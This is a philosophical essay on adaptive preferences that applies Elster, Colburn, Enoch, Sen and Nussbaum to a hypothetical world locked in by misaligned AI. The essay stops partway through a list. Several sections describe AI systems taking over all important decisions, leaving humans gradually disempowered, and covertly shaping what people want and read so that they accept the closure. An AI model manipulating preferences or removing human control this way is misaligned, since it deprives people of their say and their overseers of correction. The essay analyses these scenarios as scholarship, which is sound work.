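# Adaptive preferences: whether people content with lost options are flourishing or harmed

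## What adaptive preferences are, and the locked-in world as a test case

An adaptive preference is a preference a person has because other options are, or seem, out of reach. The usual illustration is Aesop's fable in which a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and walks off saying that they are sour and he doesn't need them. Such preferences trouble philosophers and economists because much moral and political thinking treats getting what one wants as good for a person, or at least as evidence of what is good for her. But if people come to want only what is available, someone with very little can have everything she wants.

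Suppose a young man expects to fish from his father's boat. The fish stock collapses, the government closes the fishery for good, and he takes a warehouse job inland. For a year or two he misses the sea. At forty he says that fishing was a cold, dangerous trade and that he would not go back if the fishery reopened. His daughter, born inland, has never wanted to fish.

Strictly, a preference is a ranking. To prefer warehouse work to fishing is to want it more when comparing the two, though many writers use the word loosely for desires in general. A person's feasible set contains the options she can choose among. An option is foreclosed when it has left that set and cannot realistically be restored, as with the fisherman's trade. Whether his later preference is adaptive depends on its cause. It is adaptive if he ranks fishing low because he cannot have it, but not if he ranks it low because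 he saw what the work did to his father's hands, though he might use the same words in both cases. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes the typical case as one in which people scale back their desires to match what is probable or at least possible. The term also covers preferences that formed under a narrow set of options from the start. The daughter, who never had a larger desire to scale back, may have such a preference.

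Contentment is a person's own favourable report or feeling about her life. It differs from preference satisfaction, which is the world being as she wants it to be, whether or not she feels pleased. A person can also report contentment while still wanting something she lacks. In Aphra Behn's 1687 verse version of the fable, the fox is "grieved in his heart" while he forces a careless smile. He still wants the grapes, so his preference has not adapted. Psychologists who study happiness usually understand it as contentment or life satisfaction and measure it by self-report, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. If a questionnaire asked only about satisfaction, a fox who had stopped wanting grapes and one who was pretending could give the same answer.

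### Three questions about an adaptive preference

It is easy to run together how the fisherman's preference arose, whether he is worse off, and whether anyone else may override it.

How the fisherman came to dislike fishing is a matter of his psychology and history. The political theorist Jon Elster, whose analysis began the modern debate, argued that adaptation undermines a person's autonomy. Colburn (2011) agrees in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, arguing that adaptation is unconscious and so works by covert influence. On his view, the person is necessarily unaware of the true explanation of her preference, so she has not decided on it for herself. If Colburn is right, something is wrong with the fisherman's dislike of fishing, but it does not follow that his life is going badly, since people also drift into good marriages and careers for reasons they never notice.

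Whether he is worse off depends on what we compare his life with. He may be worse off than if the fishery had stayed open, but much better off than if he had spent twenty years pining for it. The answer also depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which is what philosophers mean by well-being. Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls his taxonomy the standard one, though it argues for a more expansive map. On hedonistic theories, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On desire-fulfilment theories, it goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled throughout her life, which may include desires she has since dropped, such as the fisherman's at eighteen. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they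 want them; friendship and knowledge are common entries. Adapted preferences are a hard case for these theories because a person can have pleasure and satisfied desires while lacking things on the list. A person flourishes if her life goes well by whichever theory is correct.

Whether others may override the preference is a moral and political matter. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, points out that anyone who defends universal norms has to treat some objects of desire as more central than others for political purposes. A government can act on such a ranking by opening a school without requiring anyone to attend. Overriding a particular adult's stated wish is a larger step. Even an official who was certain that the fisherman would be happier on the coast would need further justification for moving him there.

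The academic literature is split along the same lines. Terlazzo (2015), in *Adaptive preferences*, distinguishes philosophical accounts meant to explain well-being for its own sake from political accounts meant to help reduce oppression, and finds the political ones less fully worked out. She wants each kind to borrow from the other. That is reasonable, as long as we don't assume that judging someone to be badly off justifies intervening, or that a decision not to intervene means the person is doing well.

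### Lock-in and the loss of human influence

The fisherman lost his trade but kept his vote, his choice of town and the chance to retrain. Some writers on artificial intelligence describe a far wider loss of options, in which a whole society can no longer change course. They call this lock-in, a term with an older use in the study of technology. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses it for the strong path dependence that sets in when a technology becomes so widespread that changing paths is extremely difficult. The term is neutral in this paper, so a locked-in path may be a good one. The paper's example is nuclear weapons, which changed warfare permanently once the world knew how to use them.

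*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the idea to values and regimes. Rulers have always had trouble keeping their supporters loyal. Advanced AI might remove that problem, since a regime could in effect store and copy itself in AI systems whose values stay fixed. AI could also strengthen surveillance and let people make binding commitments of indefinite length, and a global government would have no rival states. A locked-in world, in the general sense, is a society whose human members can no longer change its basic direction.

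The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, counts one class of such worlds among the existential catastrophes, the events that destroy humanity's long-term potential. Beside extinction and unrecoverable collapse he places the unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He then divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives examples of each in its entry on dystopia:

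- Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, which persists because people cannot coordinate a way out. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give himself strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule.
- Some people want an enforced dystopia and the rest have to live in it. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the familiar fictional case, and North Korea arguably a local real one.
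- Most or all of the inhabitants want a desired dystopia. The entry's example comes from Nick Bostrom, who imagined a technologically brilliant society that has outsourced so much to digital minds that no conscious being remains.

Bostrom's extreme example avoids a difficulty, because on most views a world where nobody is conscious contains nobody who could be well or badly off. A desired dystopia full of conscious, contented people is much harder to judge, and it is not obviously a dystopia at all. According to the entry, what counts as a dystopia also depends on the moral theory. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, might call a world dystopian even if it permanently gave everyone the life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because so much more happiness was attainable. Everyone in that world could be living well. Calling it a dystopia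 in this sense means only that it lacks value it could have had, which leaves open whether anyone in it has been harmed by what happened to them.

AI is one way such a closure might come about. A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its makers or the people affected did not intend. It need not be conscious or hostile; its training may have produced objectives that differ from those its designers intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses a broader notion, on which any system, including an economy or a state, is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. On that definition, a system that changed people's wants until they matched its output would count as well aligned. The narrower definition avoids this result because it ties misalignment to what people intended beforehand.

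Kulveit and colleagues also give the most detailed account of how people could lose their influence without a coup by machines. They note that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it is more because the systems depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and payments for labour around 60%. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

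If AI can do the work and the thinking more cheaply, people are no longer needed for them and lose the leverage that came with being needed. Competition speeds the change, because firms and states that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't. It is also hard to use one system to make up for people's loss of influence in another. For example, a state that supports its citizens by taxing AI profits no longer depends on them for revenue, and starts to resemble the oil states whose governments can ignore the public.

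The outcome could be comfortable. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth, the economy grows, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, while human decisions matter less and less. The researchers regard this as an enormous loss of human potential even if the quality of life never drops below its present level. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. The researchers think the process could plausibly end in extinction, so they do not predict that a comfortable disempowerment would last for ever.

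*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) doubts that events would run so smoothly. People already know about the danger, and that awareness can influence their decisions, which makes branching and contested futures more likely than a quiet slide. This is a serious objection to the scenario as a prediction, but a weaker one to using the comfortable outcome as a hypothetical.

A loss of influence might still be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026), defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of meaningful human influence over civilization's long-term trajectory, with no realistic means of restoring it. People might survive and prosper under those conditions. Delegating decisions to machines does not meet the definition on its own, because people may still be able to overrule or replace the machines and revise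 the rules they work under.

The same paper distinguishes effective human agency at a time *t*, written *H*(*t*), from *Q*, the probability that people will keep or regain such agency given some hazardous AI process. *H*(*t*) runs from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence) on a scale that is conceptual rather than measured. Agency may recover after a period of low *H*, and even a low *Q* is a forecast that may be wrong. Showing that the loss is permanent therefore requires explaining why people could not regain agency, and evidence of a long interruption is not enough.

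### The test case

Imagine a world in which people are safe, prosperous and content. AI systems make every important decision, including which laws apply, what gets built, which research goes ahead and whether humanity ever leaves the Earth. The systems are misaligned, and have locked the world into a course that neither their makers nor the people affected intended. No person, party or government can change this or has a realistic way to regain the power to change it, and most people say they would not want to.

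The locked-in world is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that it will arise or that it would be stable if it did. It is useful as a test case because the only thing its people lack is a say over where the world is going. The people in most discussions of adaptive preferences are short of food, schooling or physical safety as well as choices, which makes it hard to tell which lack is harming them.

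The case separately stipulates that nobody can change course and that most people would not want to. If people could take back control but preferred not to, the option would still be in their feasible set, and nothing would yet suggest that their preference was adaptive. The word "most" also leaves a minority who want a say and cannot have one. In Ord's scheme, this world would be a desired dystopia if it were a dystopia at all, which is part of the dispute.

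The case differs between people who lived through the closure and people born after it. Those who lived through it once had some influence over the future, or belonged to a species that did, and many of them would have wanted to keep it. Like the fisherman, they had an earlier want whose disappearance needs explaining, and their present condition can be compared with an earlier one. People born later are like his daughter. Their wants formed inside the closed world, and they themselves never had more say than they have now.

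People may also become content in either of two ways. They may adjust to the new order unaided, as they would to a new town or the loss of a trade, or the AI systems may deliberately shape their wants to make them content. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes some of the means of doing this. A platform can learn which emotional states keep people engaged, tailor its persuasion to each person and make it psychologically hard to leave. An AI delegate can carry out someone's stated objective while steadily reducing her ability to revise it.

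Deliberately shaping people's preferences is not always sinister. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that public health bodies try to change people's preferences about smoking and drug use, and that defenders of these efforts see them as a necessary response to wants that addiction and misinformation have already distorted. An objection to shaping in the locked-in world must therefore rest on something more than the shaping itself, such as its purpose or the fact that nobody could refuse it.

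The boundary between the two causes is not sharp either. Kulveit and colleagues observe that culture forms people's preferences as well as reflecting them. In a world where AI systems produce most of the culture, then, even people who adjust unaided do so in surroundings that those systems made. The difference has to be that in the shaped version the systems select what people see and hear because it reconciles them to the closure, while in the unaided version any such effect is a by-product. Someone living in that world might have no way to tell which had happened to her.

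## Sour grapes: when losing an option changes what a person wants

Jon Elster set out the problem in *Sour grapes*, a 1982 essay on utilitarianism. The utilitarians he had in mind judge an arrangement by how far people get what they want, in total or on average. Elster asked why people's wants should be the standard for judging an arrangement that may already have shaped them.

Suppose a government asks fishermen, fifteen years after closing their fishery, whether it should reopen, and most say no. An official who bases decisions on what people want keeps it closed and reasons that nobody is losing anything. But if the men turned against fishing because they could no longer fish, the closure produced their answers, and the official is using an effect of the policy to justify the policy. Elster makes the same point about the fox. A utilitarian finds no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox,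 since he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he is convinced he cannot have them.

The men may be happier inland, but their answer is poor evidence of it, because they might give the same answer if the closure had not been good for them and they had got used to it over time.

If people's wants adapted without limit, we could not use them to rank social arrangements. Richard Holton makes this point in his preface to a later edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the book in which Elster reworked the essay. People with infinitely adaptive preferences come to want whatever they get. Whether they get elections or a dictator, all their wants are satisfied, so a theory on which we should satisfy wants gives no reason to choose one over the other. Holton also reports Elster's separate complaint that the fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he managed without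 them. This complaint rests on intuition, but someone who lacks the intuition can still accept the first argument.

Real people's ability to adapt probably does have limits. Breakey observes that those who face widespread powerlessness often develop no new wants and become resigned. He takes this as a hint that some control over one's life is a need. The people in the locked-in world still run their own households and friendships, so they may never become resigned in this way.

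Elster's main historical example was the Industrial Revolution, where the question is whether things were better in 1850 than in 1750. Perhaps most people in 1750 would have preferred life in 1750, and most people in 1850 life in 1850, in which case counting preferences gives no answer. A reviewer of Elster's book in the London Review of Books thought this argument was much too hasty. Hardly anyone was alive at both dates, so it is unclear who is comparing what. Someone in 1850 who imagines being Joe Higgins a century earlier might say that he would find Higgins's life tough, but that it would probably have been all right if he had grown up as Higgins. The reviewer preferred to ask which of the two men was happier, which is sensible but isn't a question about preferences. The same difficulty arises for people born after a lock-in, because they would be comparing their own lives with lives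 they never had.

### Other ways for wants and options to match

A person's wants can fit her options without her having adapted. Elster distinguished adaptation from several other processes that can lead to the same fit.

In precommitment, a person's wants determine her options. Ulysses, the main example in Elster's previous book, had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He was not free to leave the mast because he had wanted to be unable to leave. If humanity had knowingly bound itself to the rule of AI systems, precommitment might explain why people were content with it. The test case excludes this explanation because nobody intended the course the systems fixed.

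In manipulation, somebody else fits a person's wants to her options. Elster objected to the kind of reasoning that infers manipulation whenever contentment suits those in charge. The London Review of Books reports his view that a belief's serving some group's interest does not explain why people hold it, and that somebody has to show how the interest produced the belief. Contented people would be convenient for the systems that run a locked-in world, but they might have become content on their own.

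Learning also changes what people want. The fisherman may take up warehouse work reluctantly and discover that he enjoys the company and the regular hours. If he now prefers the job because of that experience, he should still prefer it when the fishery reopens. An adaptive preference, according to Breakey's reading of Elster, tends to reverse quickly when the lost option comes back. This suggests testing a preference by restoring the lost option, but nobody could do so in a locked-in world, where the option never comes back.

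Character planning is the hardest to distinguish from adaptation. A person who does this knows that her options are limited and deliberately reshapes her wants to suit them, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster opens the chapter *Sour grapes* by quoting Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes. A Buddhist tries to see through the desire for the grapes and does not need to believe that they are bad.

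Elster gives some signs of adaptation. It works "behind the back" of the person, and it tends to overshoot, changing her wants more than her situation requires. It also usually downgrades what she has lost, whereas character planning usually upgrades what she still has. In the locked-in world, a man who says he now has time for his children and his garden is upgrading what remains. One who says people were never fit to decide anything is downgrading what he has lost, and probably overshooting. Breakey suspects that in cases of this kind the old want often survives, hidden by a habit of dwelling on the lost thing's defects. Psychologists have tested such rationalising in the laboratory.

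These marks would be much less useful for detecting deliberate shaping. A capable system trying to reconcile people to losing an option could make the remaining options more attractive and fit people's wants to them exactly. Those people would then look like Stoics who had successfully adjusted their own wants.

Whether a preference is adaptive also depends on what the person is comparing. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a teenager who most wants to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She finds that she lacks the talent for music and chooses philosophy. If she simply prefers philosophy to law, she has not adapted, because she always had that preference. Her preference is adaptive in an interesting sense only if she comes to rank philosophy above music, and would do so even if she could compose. Nor has she adapted if she gives up music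 on learning that she would lose her friendships by pursuing it. Most people in the test case say they would not want to change course, but some of them may be thinking of the upheaval. Finding out would require asking them whether they would want a say if they could have it without risk or sacrifice.

### Influences that work only in the dark

Elster claims that adaptation undermines autonomy and that character planning does not, or at least not in the same way. To defend this claim he needs an account of autonomy, and *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Ben Colburn's reply, objects that he never gives one. Elster tries several definitions, finds fault with them all and settles for treating autonomy as a "mere residual", meaning whatever remains once we exclude the desires that irrational mechanisms produced. Adaptation is one of those mechanisms, so the account is circular, because it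 can explain why adaptation is bad for autonomy only by defining autonomy as what we have without adaptation.

Colburn also finds three different ways of separating adaptation from character planning in Elster's text, and thinks none of them works:

- Adaptation is a "purely causal" process, while planning is conscious engineering. But conscious decisions have causes too, unless planners somehow escape the physical world.
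- Adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious. But most wants form unconsciously. Nobody has to cultivate a desire for sleep at the end of the day, and it would be odd to call the desire a threat to autonomy.
- In adaptation, drives shape a person's preferences, while in planning her meta-preferences do, which are her preferences about what to prefer. Against this Colburn uses a case of Marilyn Friedman's. A wife would rather not wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of such disobedient wishes, and so she suppresses them. Her wish for obedience may itself come from brainwashing, or from the lack of any other life open to her. Yet on this reading she is planning her character.

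Colburn's repair begins by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for herself when she would endorse her values on reflection and that reflection is independent. Covert influence destroys this independence. An influence is covert if it can explain why she wants something only while it stays hidden from her. In an example Colburn borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people leave their seats wanting some. They suppose they want it because ice cream is delicious. If they learned about the frames, they might still want it, but the frames alone would no longer explain why. They would either have found reasons of their own or feel the want as an unwelcome craving.

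The fox is in the same position as the filmgoers. He cannot think the grapes are sour while recognising that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. Hunger is different, because knowing its cause does not remove it. A planned change of character also survives such knowledge, since the planner knows what she is doing. She can even hire an expert in covert persuasion to help her, as long as the decision to do so is her own.

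People who adjust to a lock-in unaided may pass or fail this test. A woman who says, "I can't change it, and I would rather not spend my life grieving" passes, because she knows the real cause of her change of heart and the change persists. The man who has decided that humans were never fit to govern may fail, because he might give up that belief if he saw where it came from. Shaping by AI systems fails if it depends on secrecy, for instance if people find the news reassuring only because they think it is a fair selection. It would pass if the systems announced a course of training in contentment and the training worked on people who knew its purpose. That result is uncomfortable if nobody was free to decline the course, but Colburn offers secrecy as one way of losing independence and leaves room for others.

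Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, denies that Colburn has shown anything wrong with even covertly formed wants. The original cause of a want may differ from what sustains it, and neither is the same as what would justify it. A filmgoer who learns about the hidden frames and still wants an ice cream does not obviously have a defective desire. Bruckner thinks Colburn may be willing to add that a hidden origin counts against a want only if the person would repudiate the want on learning of it, in which case the two hardly disagree.

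### Wants a person would stand by

Bruckner had already defended many adaptive preferences along similar lines. He holds that such a preference is rational if the person "would endorse it upon reflection" (quoted in Breakey). She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it. In his reply to Colburn, Bruckner makes explicit that she must reflect on how she came to have the preference as well as on what she prefers.

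Breakey supports his view with the case of Amy, whose parents coerced her into relentless tennis practice as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game for the exercise and the competition. Stopping her now because of what her parents did would harm her again. Many people in a locked-in world might stand by their contentment in the same way, including some whose wants the systems had shaped.

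Whatever shaped a person's want may also have shaped the standards they judge it by. Enoch describes a woman in a society where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She wants to give up her food, wants to be the kind of wife who does so, and would endorse both wishes if she thought about them. Enoch takes her wholehearted approval as a sign of how deep the oppression goes. A system that can change what people want could presumably also change what they approve of wanting. The endorsement test is therefore weak evidence for people whose wants a system has shaped, unless they reflect with standards the system did not supply.

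Luc Bovens looked for the fault in a person's reasons. In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), he argues that character planning leaves her with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains the idea, a planner revises her reasons for her rankings, while the fox downgrades one particular thing without changing his views about things of that type. Suppose the fisherman says he dislikes fishing because it is cold and dangerous, but he envies his brother, who crews a lifeboat in winter. He has turned against one cold and dangerous job but not against such jobs in general. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* similarly proposes that people alter the meaning of the reasons behind a new preference. In the locked-in world, "having a say" might come to mean that the systems take one's tastes into account.

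Colburn rejects Bovens's proposal, agreeing with David Zimmerman that it wrongly focuses on the content of preferences and so misses important kinds of adaptation. The test case gives another reason to doubt it. People who adjust unaided will often be inconsistent, like a man who thinks humans cannot govern themselves but is proud of the housing cooperative he chairs. Systems that shaped people carefully could remove such inconsistencies. Judged by coherence, the manipulated would then do better than people who had adjusted by themselves.

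The Stoics thought it a mistake to go on wanting what one cannot get. Breakey defends a version of their view he calls Hellenistic adaptation. A hopeless desire brings disappointment when we pursue it and anxiety while the outcome depends on luck. Some desires are unpleasant just to have, and those we keep failing to satisfy get in the way of others we could satisfy. A person who gives up such a desire for the sake of her own happiness has acted sensibly. She has changed her wants to fit the world, unlike the fox, who changed his beliefs about it to match what he wanted. Breakey requires only that she be aware, at some level, that pursuing the desire is getting her nowhere and making her unhappy. She does not need full Stoic training.

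This is the best defence of people who adjust to a lock-in unaided, given that they really cannot reverse it. It applies less well when someone deliberately shapes their wishes. If soothing messages make a woman's wish for a say fade before she ever feels frustrated, she has not learned from experience that the wish was hopeless. She may be happier without it, but that is not why she dropped it.

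The Stoics also valued adaptation as a route to freedom. Epictetus taught that anyone who can grant or withhold what you want is your master, so a free person wants nothing that depends on others. By that standard, people in the locked-in world do not become free by giving up the wish to steer society, because they still want safety, prosperity and medical care, which all depend on the systems. To be free in Epictetus's sense, they would also have to stop minding whether they had these things, and nothing in the test case indicates that these comfortable people could do that.

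Breakey defends a person's adapted preference as an authority on what happens to her, but not as a guide to what opportunities other people should have. A woman in a repressive society may reasonably decide that a working life is not for her. If she concludes that it would be wrong for her daughters even under better laws, she is reasoning like the fox. Likewise, people who had come to accept a lock-in could not accept it on their children's behalf. Breakey applies the same distinction to examples from the capability theorists Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, many of which he thinks show resignation or moral indoctrination instead of changed wants.

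### When injustice explains the want

The reviewer in the London Review of Books asked why we should call spontaneous adaptation irrational rather than "non-rational but fortunate". Most of us come to like what we can get, and the reviewer saw nothing wrong with this unless it involved some further fault, such as self-delusion.

Enoch has an answer, though he does not think much depends on it. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to hold the belief but no evidence that it is true. Likewise, the fox's misery at wanting grapes he cannot reach gives him a reason to stop wanting them, but it is not evidence about the grapes. Many philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind. Enoch concludes that adaptive preferences are often irrational in this respect, even when adapting is the wisest thing to do, but that this does not make them any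 less the person's own.

Enoch thinks a preference does suffer an autonomy deficit when it was shaped by unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights. The hungry wife's preference has this deficit, but the fox's does not, because nobody wronged him. It would if the grapes were rightfully his, Aesop had taken them away for the sake of the story, and the fox had then come to prefer going without. The injustice also has to shape the preference in the right way. Someone whose kidnapper locks him up for years in a room with a piano may come to love playing, and that love is his own because it has nothing to do with the wrongness of the kidnapping. Enoch admits that he cannot say exactly what the right way is. He also thinks the deficit grows with the seriousness of the injustice and with how much the injustice contributed to the preference.

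Whether an unaided adjustment to lock-in passes Enoch's test therefore depends on whether the closure wronged the people who adjusted. If they were entitled to a say in where their society is going, the closure took that from them, and their adjusted wants result from an injustice. If the closure was only a misfortune, like the collapse of the fish stock, their wants may have no deficit. Developers can wrong people without intending the outcome, by exposing them to a known risk. Since Enoch typically requires an injustice to the person herself, someone born after the closure would fail his test only if she too was entitled to a say.

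Deliberately shaping people's wants fails more clearly, because doing so without their permission would normally violate their rights, whether or not closing the option was justified. This would be true even if the new wants were better. Enoch finds a deficit even in an imagined case where someone wants bad things until others use unjust means to improve his preferences.

Acting on a preference with this deficit lacks the value that authorship of one's own life would have given it. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, notes that on Enoch's view such choices also lose some of their usual protection against interference. But Enoch separates authorship from sovereignty, which is having the last word about one's own life. The hungry wife still has sovereignty, and disregarding her decision would often violate it.

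Injustice alone may be too crude a criterion. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Richard Pettigrew argues that how a preference forms also matters. His example is Holt, who has never wanted children but gives in to unjust pressure from a partner and from society to have one. Through caring for the child daily, Holt comes to see play that had looked dull and repetitive as a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that Holt's later consent to a second child would be fully valid, because the new preference came from close attention to the thing Holt now wants.

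Pettigrew contrasts this with someone who adopts the required preferences as the safest way to avoid punishment, and with someone who has only ever met one view of what makes a life worthwhile. The threat of punishment leaves little room to make up one's own mind, while exposure to a single view may leave that room but takes away the alternatives a person would need. Involuntary hypnosis is worse than either. On this account, a person who lives under a lock-in for years, pays attention to what the life is like and comes to value it could have a preference that counts in full, even if the lock-in was unjust. Systems that select what people see and hear resemble Pettigrew's controlled information environment, and systems that install a preference directly resemble the hypnotist.

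### Someone who knows the whole story

Imagine a woman who campaigned against handing control to AI systems and lived through the loss of human control. Twenty years later she is content. She then learns from a complete and accurate account of what happened that she stopped caring partly because there was no hope and partly because the systems had chosen what she read. She spends a year thinking about this, talks to people who still object, and decides she prefers the world as it is, even to one in which people could safely have a say.

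She now passes Colburn's test, because her approval no longer depends on ignorance of its causes. She also passes Bruckner's, because she has examined both the preference and its origin. She satisfies Bovens if she applies her reasons consistently, rather than dismissing human judgement in politics while relying on it everywhere else. Elster's account is harder to apply. He judged a want by how it formed, and hers formed without her awareness, though what she has done since looks more like character planning.

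Enoch allows that a person can make a tainted preference her own. She may have to understand what was wrong with its history and then endorse it "with her eyes wide open", and her motives for endorsing it must not carry the same taint. If the systems also taught her to value calm above everything, and she approves of the closure because it is calm, then her year of study has not made the preference her own. In a footnote, Enoch cautions that people who recognise that a preference is adaptive and keep it anyway are unusual enough that he has little confidence in anyone's judgements about them.

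Most of the contented people in the test case have made no such inquiry. This need not matter for Bruckner, whose test depends only on what they would endorse if they did reflect, or for Colburn, who requires only a disposition to endorse. Enoch wants something more active where there is an injustice to overcome. A whole population that had never looked into the matter could therefore pass Bruckner's test and fail Enoch's. To find out what they would endorse, somebody would have to tell many of them the full story and leave them free to argue about it. In the shaped version of the case, that could happen only if the systems that choose what people read let the story through.

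## The capability approach: contentment measured against what people can do and be

Elster, Colburn and Enoch ask how a want formed or whether the person could stand by it. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum start instead from the person's situation. Their capability approach judges how well someone is doing by what she is actually able to do and be, regardless of what she has come to want.

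Suppose two women stay at home on election day. One is Amish and believes that taking part in politics is wrong, though she thinks other people should have the vote. The other has the same legal right to vote but faces violence if she leaves the house. Nussbaum mentions women in both positions in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as voting, reading or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Neither woman votes, so their functioning is the same in this respect, but only the Amish woman has the capability to vote. In Nussbaum's view, the state has not secured the other woman's right until she can use it.

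Suppose that after thirty years the second woman says politics is men's business and she has no wish to vote. She may be as content as the Amish woman, and a satisfaction survey would show no difference between them. Under the capability approach their situations still differ, because going out to vote is as dangerous for the second woman as it ever was.

### Why satisfaction understates a lasting loss

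Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation limit their desires to what seems possible. Ingrid Robeyns's textbook chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (LibreTexts) quotes his remark that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter can therefore score high on happiness or desire-fulfilment if she has learned to enjoy small mercies.

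A woman who wants ten things and has four of them is 40% satisfied. If she stops wanting five of the six she lacks, she is 80% satisfied with the same four things. An official who compared the two figures would conclude that her life had improved, and one who spent money where dissatisfaction was greatest would pass her over. That official might even favour the rich, since Nussbaum observes in *Women and Human Development* that privileged people who are used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented when it stops.

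Sen's concern is wider than Elster's in that it includes women who never wanted some basic good because they had always gone without it, or because others told them it was not for people like them. It could therefore extend to people born after a lock-in. But it is also narrower, since Sen worries only about goods that are basic to any life. The fisherman's change of heart about fishing would not trouble him.

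The contentment may still be real. Sen writes in *The Standard of Living* (1987), "You could be happy, without having much freedom." He also argues that even if everyone reports her feelings accurately, being unable to get enough food matters in itself, and not only because the person minds. Nussbaum adds that even if someone could engineer people to adapt reliably to a very low standard of living, it would remain an open question whether that was good or right.

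This second argument matters more for the locked-in world, where people have what they need materially and may be right about how they feel. It applies to them only if lacking a say over society's direction is bad whether or not anyone minds, as lacking food is. Sen's examples of hunger and illness don't settle whether it is.

### Ten things a just society secures

Sen has never endorsed a list of the most important capabilities, because he thinks people should settle the matter by democratic deliberation. Nussbaum thinks we cannot criticise adapted wants without such a list. For example, she wanted as a child to be the best opera singer in the world, and later adjusted her ambitions to what she could achieve. Like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, she stopped wanting what she could not have, but that change does not need correcting. Elster had in mind people under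 feudalism who did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that to explain why their case is worse than hers, he needs an account of what people have a right to.

She offers such an account in a list of ten central capabilities. A person should be able to have or do the following:

1. Life: live to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: be healthy, with enough food and adequate shelter.
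3. Bodily integrity: move about freely, be safe from assault, and make her own choices about sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: use her mind in a way informed by education and protected by free expression.
5. Emotions: love, grieve, long for things and feel justified anger.
6. Practical reason: form a conception of the good and reflect critically on the plan of her life.
7. Affiliation: live with and for other people, and have the social basis of self-respect.
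8. Other species: live in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laugh and enjoy recreation.
10. Control over her environment: take an effective part in the political choices that govern her life, and hold property and seek work on equal terms with others.

A society that does not guarantee all of these up to some threshold is not fully just, however rich it is, and doing well on nine does not make up for neglecting the tenth. The fisherman still has everything on the list after the closure, because the list includes the right to seek work but not the right to a particular trade.

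Jayamma, an Indian woman whom Nussbaum describes, lacked several of the ten central capabilities on Nussbaum's list. She worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children. She also did all the housework. She did not protest, because she knew this was how things were and would be. According to Nussbaum, she did not even see it as a wrong. To object, she would have had to recognise both that her situation was bad and that she had a right to a better one.

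Nussbaum deliberately treats these preferences unequally. When a society chooses its basic principles, a habitual preference for going without an item on her list does not count, but a habitual preference for having it does. She defends this apparent bias partly by arguing that once people come to want the central capabilities, they tend to keep wanting them. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met severely malnourished women who had no reliable clean water and who, until a government programme reached them, had not thought of themselves as unhealthy. Afterwards they complained more than before, and lobbied local officials for water, electricity and a health visitor. Asked what had changed most, they answered, "We are cleaner now." Nussbaum thinks no such story could plausibly be told in reverse, with women who had learned to read or to demand clean water choosing to give it up.

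She admits that the pattern does not hold for every item. People used to living close to nature can adjust to living without it, and vice versa, so she has less confidence in the eighth capability.

Some economists and philosophers hoped to avoid a list by asking what people would want if they knew the facts. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person reflects repeatedly on the available information, with no pressure from authority, no rewards and no evaluative language. He counts the desires that survive as rational. Nussbaum replies that keeping authority out already expresses a commitment to independence. Brandt also wants the process to remove exaggerated desires for money or love, but calling a desire exaggerated requires a view about how much is appropriate. She would rather state her values openly. Her reply also bears on Bruckner's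 test of what a person would endorse on reflection, since that test requires a judgment about which conditions make reflection trustworthy.

### Khader, Begon and Terlazzo

The philosopher Serene Khader looked for a definition that would tell development workers when a preference gives them reason to intervene. She calls the worrying ones inappropriately adaptive. As Robeyns reports the definition, a preference is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

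1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that were not conducive to her basic flourishing.
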